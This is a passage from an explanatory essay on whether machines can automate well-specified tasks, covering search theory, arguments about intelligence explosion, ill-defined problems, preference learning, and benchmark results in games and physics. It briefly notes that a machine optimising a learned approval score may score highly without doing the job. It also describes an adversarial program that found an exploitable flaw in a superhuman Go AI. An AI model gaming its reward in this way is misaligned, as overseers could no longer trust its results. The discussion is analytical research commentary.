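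The search is so slow because its only guide is a preference for short programs. Suppose a better guide, trained on earlier problems, gives the same 50-bit program a 2^−20 share of the time. The search then needs about 2^20 × 1,000 steps, which take about one second, making it about a billion times faster. But the shares still can't add up to more than one, so the guide must give many other programs less time, and a guide that gives larger shares to the wrong programs makes the search slower. The time needed to train and use the guide also counts towards the total.

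Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of the theory, suggested in 1985 how a machine could build up such knowledge. As Chedid explains, the machine would store its solutions to earlier problems and refer to them in new programs. A long program could then become a short list of references, and every bit saved would halve the search. Language models that suggest code guide the search in a different way, and several working systems for automated design now rely on them.

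### Hutter's theorem and the Gödel machine

Levin search has to check answers, and for some problems no quick check is known. It also multiplies the running time by an enormous factor. Marcus Hutter removed both restrictions, at a price. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), he described a single procedure that takes a formal specification and an input *x*, and produces the right output within this time:

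5 tₚ(x) + dₚ · time(tₚ)(x) + cₚ

The terms have the following meanings:

- p is any program for which a proof exists that it meets the specification and never exceeds a stated time limit.
- tₚ(x) is that time limit for the input x.
- time(tₚ)(x) is the time it takes to calculate the limit, which is often short.
- dₚ and cₚ are constants, which depend on the program and its proof but stay the same for every input.

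The bound applies to every such program, including ones that nobody has discovered. Hutter's example was multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each. The standard method takes roughly 2*n*^3 steps, and a known faster one takes a multiple of *n*^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method existed that took only a multiple of *n*^2 log *n*. If one does exist, with the required proof, Hutter's procedure will take at most five times as long on large enough tables.

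The procedure runs three processes in parallel. The first uses 10% of the computing time to search all possible proofs for any showing that some program meets the specification within some time limit. The second uses another 10% to calculate these limits for the actual input. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest limit found so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, switching programs whenever one with a lower limit is found. Because of the doubling, these runs can take up to four times the program's limit. They get only 80% of the computing time, so the overall factor is 4 divided by 0.8, which is five.

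The constants make the procedure impractical. The constant dₚ is 40 × 2^*m*, where *m* is the combined length in bits of the program and of the rule for calculating its time limit. The constant cₚ is 40 × 2^(*k*+1), where *k* is the length of the proof in bits, multiplied by a further factor for checking proofs. A proof of just 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, makes cₚ larger than 10^302 steps. The procedure catches up with a good program only on inputs larger than anyone will ever have. Hutter conceded that his bounds on the constants were "tremendous" and warned that the usual mathematical notation, which ignores constants, does not distinguish 10^42 from 1.

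The procedure also can't recognise a good program, even one that always works, without a proof that it meets a formal specification. This excludes most neural networks, which people trust because of tests. Hutter wrote that his theorem is no help at all for poorly specified problems. Even the delivery round, which is specified exactly, gets a weaker guarantee. No good and easily calculated time limit is known for programs that find the shortest route, so the factor of five becomes 5 + dₚ.

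Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003, applies proof search to its own program. It starts with any working program and with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its goal and what it may assume about its surroundings. While it works, it also searches for a proof that changing part of its code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the change, which can even replace the part that searches for proofs. Because the machine would change itself only when the improvement was certain, given its axioms, it would miss every improvement that it could not prove, and it might wait an extremely long time for the first proof.

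### Design as a set of services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that design can be automated without a single machine that rewrites itself. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks as services. Research and development also consists of tasks, and as machines take these over one by one, some services will develop new ones. Drexler expected this to speed up progress in AI until services covered nearly everything that people want done. In his slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he equated automated service development with general intelligence.

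In the delivery firm's case, one service might propose route-planning programs, another might test them on last month's addresses, and a third might compare the results with what dispatchers prefer. The firm would receive a new route planner, and none of the services would have changed its own code. In Drexler's view, optimising a system for a limited task is itself a limited task. He also held that systems can focus on a task without a formal specification, since they can learn to predict what people will approve of. His proposal is therefore less demanding than Hutter's, but there is no proof that the results will be good. It depends on accurate predictions of approval, particularly for designs unlike any people have seen.

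The proposal avoids Good's assumption that one machine surpasses people at everything. It is also easier to test, because researchers can check which development tasks machines already do and whether this has sped up AI research. Some AI companies have tried to measure the speedup. Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler thought that his abstract model still fitted quite well, although large language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected. One language model can write code, translate and plan, so the many services may be uses of a few general systems.

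### Chollet's objections

François Chollet, who created the widely used machine-learning library Keras, rejected Good's conclusion in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky aimed only to show that Chollet's arguments fail, not to make the full case for an explosion.

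Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems. He thought every intelligent system is specialised for its own problems, body and surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that some methods are much more general than others in the real world. A rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of heads works for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, works for a coin with any fixed bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 67%. A person is more general still, and will notice if heads and tails alternate. Yudkowsky's reply answers the no-free-lunch argument well, but it does not show how general a machine designer would have to be or how much experience it would need.

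Chollet also argued that no individual can build an advanced AI system alone. Civilisation does it, with books, computers and the work of countless people, so he expected that a single AI would be no more able than a single person to build something better than itself. Yudkowsky argued that this relies on a false general rule, because single systems have overtaken humanity's accumulated efforts before. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself for three days, without any human games, and became far stronger than the best human players.

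The example refutes the general rule, but Go is unusually favourable to machines. Its rules are exact, a computer can simulate them perfectly, and every practice game ends with a definite result. Some design tasks, such as making a sorting program faster, are similar. But it can take weeks of expensive training to find out whether a new kind of AI model works, and longer to find out whether it is useful. Yudkowsky saw no sharp distinction between learning Go and learning to reason or do science, and asked why anyone should assume one. One possible reason is that some results take more time and money to score, and the scores are less reliable.

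Chollet's best objection is probably that bottlenecks limit self-improvement. He accepted that self-improvement happens, as when factory robots make better robots or investors reinvest their profits, but argued that when one part of a system improves, another part starts to hold it back. In the essay, he claimed that scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though science constantly improves its own tools. He repeated the bottleneck argument in an interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, where he agreed that any problem-solving process can be accelerated.

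Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks, because people find ways around them. This is a fair answer to the claim that exponential growth never happens in practice, but exponential growth can be slow. At 3% a year, output takes more than 20 years to double. He broadly agreed with Chollet about the facts of recent science, and blamed human bureaucracies for its lack of acceleration. He expected a single machine to avoid that problem but gave little evidence that it would.

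Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed more about how large bottlenecks are than about whether they exist. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but whose computers run at the usual speed, and guessed that progress might become 50 times faster. If 2% of the original time goes to things that do not speed up, such as waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can make the whole process only 50 times faster. If the share is 20%, the limit is five times. Yudkowsky's guess therefore requires a share of just under 2%, unless the researchers also find ways to need fewer experiments. Neither he nor Chollet had a measurement of that share.

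Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so the program's skill may reflect its designers' intelligence more than its own. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. His argument revives part of Lovelace's objection but does not contradict Littman, since a firm that wants shorter routes has no reason to care whether the program or the programmer deserves the credit.

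Who deserves credit for a result matters more when the task is design. Suppose engineers build a system to write route planners, and choose the components it may combine, the test problems and the scoring method. If the system writes better planners than they can, it has outperformed them at a fixed design task, as Ashby said it could. But if they then need a program for a quite different task, such as predicting missed deliveries, they may have to make all those choices again. The system would score highly on Chollet's measure only if it could take on the new task with little help from them.

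## Arguments that open-ended and under-constrained problems set a limit

Before engineers can automate a task, they have to decide what the result should achieve and which options the machine may consider. Several critics of automation think machines reach their limit at this stage, where nobody has written a specification yet or no specification would capture what people want. Littman partly agreed. He thought people stay valuable because they change the goals.

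### Ill-defined problems

The psychologist Walter Reitman gave the first extensive account of under-constrained problems in a 1964 chapter, *Heuristic Decision Procedures, Open Constraints, and the Structure of Ill-Defined Problems*, and a 1965 book. One of his examples was writing a fugue. The composer starts with little more than the requirement that the piece be a fugue, which countless pieces could satisfy. Each decision then creates further requirements. A fugue needs an exposition, a development and a conclusion, and the exposition in turn needs a theme and something to set against it.

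In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, used Reitman's account of how people think to argue that machines could work in the same way. Simon noticed that people usually define ill-structured problems only by what they lack, so he listed what a well-structured problem is supposed to have. There must be a mechanical test for recognising a solution. The solver must be able to represent every situation and move it might consider, and everything it might learn on the way. If the problem involves the outside world, the solver must predict the effects of its actions with complete accuracy. All of this must take a practical amount of computation.

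Even chess fails these conditions. A best move exists in principle, but no player can calculate it in most positions, so a program maximises a rough estimate of its chances and has to replan when the opponent does something unexpected. Simon concluded that the world contains hardly any well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver. His conditions are much stricter than the requirement that a task be well-specified, which chess easily meets because its rules determine who has won. Machines have since surpassed every human player at chess, so they can excel at a problem that is ill-structured in Simon's sense.

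Simon's main example was an architect who designs a house without copying a standard plan. The architect starts without a definite test for a good design, and no list of possible materials would be complete (Simon's included ice and camel hides). The client mentions some needs and a budget, and the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint.

The architect then divides the problem. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities include heating. When the architect gets to the heating, he or she remembers or looks up that the house should stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and how fast the walls lose heat. If the outer surface covers 2,000 square feet and each square foot loses 0.1 British thermal units an hour for each degree of difference, the house loses 0.1 × 2,000 × 75,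 or 15,000 units an hour. The vague request has now led to a small task with a definite test, which is to provide heating that can replace that loss.

Simon thought a machine could carry out a design process using two components. One solves the small problem at hand. The other recognizes familiar features in the drawings and retrieves further requirements and options from a large memory. The problem is well structured at each moment, although the design process as a whole is not.

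The small problems also affect one another. A later decision about the windows may undo the heating calculation without the architect noticing. The order of work matters too, because an architect who begins with the façade will produce a different kind of house from one who begins with the rooms. Simon compared this with a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments each worked on their own part, then met to agree on compromises when the parts conflicted.

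In 2016 the psychologist Stephen Reed reviewed more than 40 years of later research and supported Simon's view that the same principles apply to all problems, though differently as problems become less structured. Still, Simon explained how a solver could design a house more fully than how anyone would judge whether the design was good. The retrieved requirements rule out cold houses and unaffordable ones, but many very different houses satisfy them all, so in practice the client chooses among them.

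### Knowledge that people cannot state

Simon's second component has to recognise what matters, and experts often can't explain how they do this. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand, but usually cannot explain how. This was a serious obstacle while programmers had to write out every step. David Autor's *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) described it as a major constraint on traditional computers, because managers, doctors and designers constantly use judgement that they could not write down as rules.

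Autor, a labour economist, also gave the standard reply that AI has become "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". To teach a program to recognise faces, for example, engineers collect photographs labelled with names. The program uses millions of adjustable numbers to guess a name for each photograph. A training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the guess less wrong. After many repetitions, the program can recognise the same people in new photographs, though nobody has stated a rule for doing so.

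The reply succeeds because people can say what counts as success in Polanyi's example, which is correctly identifying the person in the photograph, even though they can't say how to do it. Polanyi's point therefore defeats von Neumann's promise only if the questioner has to describe a procedure rather than just the result. The reply is weaker where skilled work leaves few records to learn from. A joiner may feel that a plank is about to split, but hardly anyone has recorded thousands of such feelings along with what happened next. When people can't state the standard of success, as with a good joke, the reply also requires examples that people have judged.

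In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a program faces an infinite regress when it tries to select relevant facts. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. But it might matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. People recognise that such facts are relevant when they come across them. A program can't examine every fact, so it must select the relevant ones, and which ones are relevant depends on the situation. To recognise the situation, it must select the relevant features of that situation, which requires knowledge of a wider situation, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing already place them in a situation.

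Learning from examples weakens this argument too, because a neural network can respond to a whole context without first applying a rule to select facts. Dreyfus later accepted that networks don't need rules, but he pointed out that any set of examples fits many generalisations. A network without human needs might generalise in a way that no person would.

Sentences with ambiguous pronouns are one way to test this. In "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" refers to the councillors. If "feared" is changed to "advocated," it refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a reader needs to know something about councils and protests to tell who is meant. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan and colleagues reported that language models answered more than 90% of such questions correctly. They thought this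 showed less common sense than the test's inventors had hoped. But the result shows that a program without a body or a childhood can often use context that Dreyfus thought such a program could not use.

### Possibilities that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that the possible uses of things can't be listed in advance. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scratch a message on a wall. People will find more uses as they meet new situations, and nobody can deduce those uses from the screwdriver alone. The three authors held that living things find new uses because they have goals of their own, while an algorithm stays within the framework its programmers gave it. They concluded that AI in its current, algorithmic form can't achieve general intelligence.

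Their premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a further step. A machine doesn't need a list of all uses to find a new one, just as nobody needs a list of all English sentences to write a new one. In a limited sense, a list of uses does exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 descriptions of exactly 100 words, and a simple program could print them in order. They would include a great many uses of screwdrivers that nobody has thought of. Like Ashby's cubic centimetre of air, the list is useless because the difficulty is in selecting the good ones.

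A 2002 experiment is a counterexample of a sort to Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's argument. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and tested the candidates on real hardware. Some of the successful circuits did not oscillate by themselves. They used parts of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. Nobody had listed "aerial" as a possible use of those parts. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could fairly answer that people supplied the goal. But their argument would then be about machines that choose their own goals, and Littman's claim about precisely stated tasks does not require such machines.

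In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith gave a mathematical argument that machines cannot have general intelligence. Such a machine, they said, would have to emulate the human mind and nervous system, a complex system whose parts interact in ways that keep changing and depend heavily on context. In their view, no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough to reproduce it, and computers can only run mathematical models. They accepted that machines do very well at narrower tasks.

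The step about emulation is the easiest to doubt. A machine's results have to be at least as good as a person's, but it can produce them by different means, as a calculator does. Complex systems, of which the weather is a standard example, can also be partly predictable. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their program GraphCast, which learned from decades of past weather, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. But weather obeys fixed physical laws, and conversation has no equivalent.

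Landgrebe and Smith had made a more testable claim in 2019, that computers cannot pass Turing's test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version in which a judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes and then had to identify the person. When the language model GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a particular personality, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. A longer conversation might expose more, but the result is awkward for anyone who argues that passing is mathematically impossible, because they should be able to explain why the difficulty appears only after five minutes.

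### Problems with no correct answer

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that some problems have no solution for a machine or anyone else to find. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they called these problems "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant, and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation. They listed ten characteristics of wicked problems, including the lack of a definitive formulation and of a stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false. Every attempt counts, because a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then remove it without consequences. The solutions people look for also depend on how they explain the problem, so someone who blames street crime on too few police officers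 will propose a different remedy from someone who blames it on poverty.

Conflicting values make it especially hard to define the best answer. Suppose three residents vote on how to use a vacant plot. The first prefers a park to a clinic and a clinic to a car park. The second prefers the clinic, then the car park, then the park. The third prefers the car park, then the park, then the clinic. Two of the three prefer the park to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the park, so no scoring of the three options can agree with the majority on every pair. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this difficulty in the 18th century. A computer could easily apply any voting rule the residents adopted, but the choice of rule may decide the outcome.

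Critics have mostly attacked the sharp distinction between wicked and tame problems. According to ANZSOG's *What's so wicked about wicked problems?* (2019), the political scientist B. Guy Peters argued that relatively few government problems meet the full definition of wicked, while ordinary ones have some of the same features. Turnbull and Hoppe rejected the concept altogether in *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018). They thought that problems differ in degree, according to the political distance between the people involved, and that officials make them manageable by dividing them into sub-questions with partial answers. This resembles Simon's account of the architect, except that the parts emerge through negotiation. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* argues that the two do differ in kind, but that the difference lies in how people perceive and respond to a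 problem, so the same problem could be wicked for one group and tame for another.

For automation, the lack of repeated trials is probably the most serious of the ten characteristics. A program can play a million practice games of chess, but nobody can run a city a million times. Simulations help only as far as they resemble the city. Human planners don't get repeated trials either, and both they and machines can read about what happened elsewhere. The characteristics make the work difficult for everyone, but they don't show that people will always do it better than machines.

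In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguished decisions based on facts from those based on judgement. He would immediately accept an AI's cancer diagnosis if it were demonstrably more accurate than a doctor's. But he saw no factual answer to what immigration policy should be, or to whether one neighbour's right to play music outweighs another's right to quiet. He suggested that people might work out the rules, let machines apply them, and decide the hard cases themselves.

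If a question has no correct answer, however, people can't be more accurate than machines at answering it. Schneier's argument is better understood as an argument about who should decide. A country's citizens have a claim to decide its immigration policy because they will live under it, whether or not they are good at policy. Many decisions also mix facts with values. Whether a limit on loud music after ten o'clock would let people sleep is a factual question, and better answers to such questions may resolve some disputes that looked like conflicts of values.

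### Subjective intelligence

In Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* (2026), the psychologist Adam Mastroianni distinguished objective intelligence, which people use to find the cube root of 38,126, from subjective intelligence, which they need to work out how to live a good life. He considered the two unrelated. Psychologists find that scores on all kinds of intelligence tests are correlated, but he thought this only shows what the tests have in common, since a test needs questions with answers that someone can mark. He argued that developers can train and verify only objective intelligence, so AI could improve at it indefinitely and still lack subjective intelligence.

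His main evidence was the prose of language models, which he found grammatically faultless but lifeless. He cited three very different writers who agreed, and reported that models still failed when he asked them to imitate his own essays. His explanation was that nobody can quantify what is wrong with the prose, so developers can't minimise it.

The explanation fits the evidence less well than it seems to. If four writers agree that one text is better than another, their agreement is a measurement, and a developer can collect thousands of such comparisons without knowing why readers prefer one text. If readers disagreed, it would be hard to say that the machine lacked a definite ability. Mastroianni also knew which texts came from a machine when he judged them, so his attitude to their source may have affected his judgment of the prose. His argument is stronger for a question such as how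 to live, where people may need decades to find out whether the advice was good and may disagree even then.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expected AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns that are unfamiliar in humans. On this view, it is unsurprising if a system that excels at mathematics writes poor essays, and the poor essays are not evidence of a second kind of intelligence that machines can never have.

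### Objectives that block discovery

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that a precise goal can be an obstacle to its own achievement. The steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble it, so anyone who keeps only the ideas that seem to bring the goal closer will discard those steps. Vacuum tubes, for example, were essential to early electronic computers, but nobody trying to build a computer in the 19th century would have begun by inventing them.

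Lehman and Stanley's evidence included an earlier experiment with simulated robots in a maze. A conventional evolutionary program kept the robots that finished nearest the exit. In a hard maze, this led them into dead ends close to the exit, and the program solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley then tried novelty search, which kept the robots that finished where few earlier robots had been, regardless of the exit. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. When they opened the outer wall, novelty search lost most of its advantage because robots could keep wandering into new places forever.

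The experiment is evidence against using distance to the exit as a guide, but it is hardly evidence against what machines can do. A machine carried out the novelty search, following a rule as exact as the one it replaced, and the test of success was still whether a robot reached the exit. The search's success depended heavily on people's choice to measure novelty by where a robot finished. In a problem such as inventing a new kind of medicine, it is much less clear which differences between ideas are worth counting.

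Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to define endless discovery in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They imagined an observer who watches a system produce one artefact after another, such as designs, proofs or strategies, and tries to predict the next ones. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting the artefact made at time *T* after seeing everything up to time *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

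- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later time *T*′ with *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*). However much the observer has seen, artefacts further in the future are eventually harder to predict.
- Learnability: for any *T* and any earlier *t*, there is a time *t*′ between them with *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*). Seeing more of the history makes the artefact at *T* easier to predict.

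A machine that repeats itself fails the first condition, and a screen of random dots fails the second because watching it for longer doesn't help an observer predict it. Hughes and colleagues thought the ingredients for systems that satisfy both conditions, with people as the observers, were already available. They proposed combining large models trained on human knowledge with methods that keep generating new problems.

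Hughes and colleagues counted AlphaGo as a narrow example of an open-ended system, because its moves surprised expert players who then learned from them. But AlphaGo's goal never changed, so a system can be open-ended by their definition while working on a fixed, well-specified task. The definition also doesn't require that what the system produces be valuable. A system might keep inventing learnable new board games long after everyone had lost interest. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting, so human judgement is still part of the specification.

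### Writing the specification

A firm might want a machine to write its specifications as well as meet them. The firm would then need a second specification stating what makes a specification good. If a machine is to write that one too, the firm needs a third. If every criterion must be complete and written down, this regress never ends.

In practice, this regress ends when the client looks at the architect's drawings and agrees to them. We can therefore call a specification good if the client wants the results that meet it and doesn't want the ones that fail it. This criterion refers to a person instead of another document, so the regress stops after one step.

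Whether writing a specification is itself a well-specified task depends on whether the client has settled preferences. If so, the specification either matches them or doesn't, even if it takes many questions to find out. But the owner of a delivery firm may have no view about evening deliveries until somebody suggests them. The specification then has no preference to match on that point, and writing it partly means helping the owner decide.

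By the 1970s, machines could do some of the easier work of formalizing problems. Simon described a program he and John Hayes had built that read a simple puzzle in ordinary English and turned it into a formal problem for another program to solve. It relied on the puzzle's author having already decided what counted as a solution.

Learning from human judgement removes the need to write the criterion down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A neural network learned to give each clip a score *r*, on the assumption that a person prefers clip A to clip B with this probability:

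1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. The robot then practised to earn high scores, while people compared more clips and the network improved its estimates. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a one-legged robot had learned to do backflips. The comparisons contained at most 900 bits, which is consistent with Turing's warning that a pupil can learn little from rewards and punishments alone. The comparisons were enough because people only had to indicate the goal, and the robot learned how to reach it through practice.

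The method escapes the regress only in part. Somebody still has to choose whom to ask, what to show them and how to combine their answers when they disagree, and the example of the three residents and the vacant plot shows that more data can't always settle these choices. Some judgements also take a long time to form. People can judge a backflip in seconds, but they may need to live in a house for years to learn whether they like it. And since the learned score only estimates what people want, a machine that optimises it hard enough may score highly without doing the job.

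The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should remain uncertain about what people want and keep treating human behaviour as evidence about it. A delivery planner built this way would not have shorter routes as its final goal, and would revise its estimate of what the firm wanted when customers complained about missed deliveries. It could therefore follow at least some changes of goal without a new specification. It would still need assumptions about how behaviour reveals preferences, and these are hard to get right because people make mistakes and act on impulse.

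Human specification writers face most of the same difficulties. A consultant who interviews a firm's owner can't observe the owner's wishes directly, and may mistake a passing remark for a requirement. The firm could compare the consultant with a machine by having each write specifications for similar projects, then asking the owner a year later which results they were glad to have. That comparison would be slow and expensive, but it would treat specification writing like any other judgement task. The owner's role is different from the consultant's, because a program might predict what the owner would decide about the firm's purpose and still have no right to make that decision.

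## Results on tests with a fixed score

When a program can score a task, developers can use the score to train a machine as well as to test it. Much of the progress of language models in 2025 and 2026 came from this kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Why a reliable score helps

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with a language model that had learned to predict text, and collected mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, which differed because it picked its words partly at random. A program compared each final answer with the known one and gave the attempt a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (The researchers also rewarded correct formatting.) The training procedure then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

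advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure makes the words of the right attempts slightly more likely and those of the wrong attempts slightly less likely, and the model tries again. Nobody shows it a worked solution or marks the individual steps. DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 edition of a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad.

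If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This is McCarthy's old difficulty with a search that has no measure of partial success, so developers need problems the model already solves some of the time. Turing's warning that rewards convey little information also applies, because a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit. But automatic marking is fast. A program can check 900 numerical answers in well under a second, while Christiano and colleagues needed most of an hour of human time for 900 comparisons of a simulated robot's behavior.

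Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in *Verifiability* (2025) that older software easily automates what people can specify, while neural networks easily automate what people can verify. By "specify" he meant writing out the procedure. His distinction matches the two readings of von Neumann's promise, in which the questioner describes either a method or just the result. Karpathy added that the network must be able to start over after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each.

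The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a similar rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good answer is and a checker can judge many answers quickly and with little error. It also helps if the checker can rank answers rather than only pass or fail them. Finding a shorter delivery route than yesterday's meets all these conditions. The word "proportional" is figurative, since neither ease of training nor verifiability has a unit of measurement.

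Wei also predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. How much this covers depends on what counts as possible to solve. Anyone can check in a fraction of a second whether an input to a hash function gives the required output, but training an AI on that check would probably fail, because an input that is almost right gives an output no closer to the target than a random guess does.

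The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers. This fits Wei's rule, but AI companies had also put extra effort into those subjects, which may explain part of the acceleration.

### Games

Machines won their first famous victories over the best human players in games such as chess, where every game ends with a definite result. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and rated them largely by criteria that its engineers and chess advisers had chosen. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned each by playing against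 itself.

David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had played a thousand games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. Counting half a point for each draw, it scored 0.5745 points a game. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.5745/0.4255), or about 52 points. The close contests in top-level chess were by then between machines, since Littman's gap between the best program and the best human was 200 points, almost four times as large.

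A program can have a very high average score and still have a weakness that people can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to search for flaws in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded because KataGo did not defend it in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. Although a machine had found the trick, an amateur used it to outperform a superhuman program at a perfectly specified task.

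Chollet had objected that skill at a fixed game may reflect the work of the program's designers. He later helped create ARC-AGI-3, a test of small puzzle games that are new to the player and come without instructions. Each game is exactly specified, but only the scoring program contains the specification, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who were also new to the game. The scorers square the ratio of the human standard to the player's number of actions, so a system that takes ten times as many actions gets 1% for that level.

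When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to foundation results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. A system could score about 70% by solving every level with 19% more actions than the human standard.

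Littman's claim allows the adapted setup, because he compared people with any machine that engineers can build. The standard setup is better evidence on Chollet's question, which was how well a system learns without extra help from its designers. With either setup, the leading models went from almost nothing to roughly human efficiency, or not far below it, in eight months.

### Physics and mathematics

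Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI agents on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers nobody had published. They estimated that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. One problem asks for the Page time of a kind of black hole, roughly when information starts to escape from it. The solver has to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt the equations to four, solve them numerically without being misled at the points where they break down, and read off the answer. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

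The researchers wanted a program to mark the answers, but physicists can write the same formula in many ways. They therefore added numerical values to the questions that asked for a formula, so that each answer became a number or a list of numbers that would be hard to guess. They ran each agent once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) |
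|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few problems mean little. Astra's run with web search cost $116, or about $2.33 a problem, far less than a day of an expert's time. Every other model also missed the one problem that Astra missed in this run. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Such problems are much easier to set than to solve, and the intended solution to this one involves some play on the wording.

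Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected answer matched Astra's. Checking the answer key mainly where the best model disagrees with it could favour that model, but only slightly here, because a wrong answer is unlikely to match a wrong key by chance.

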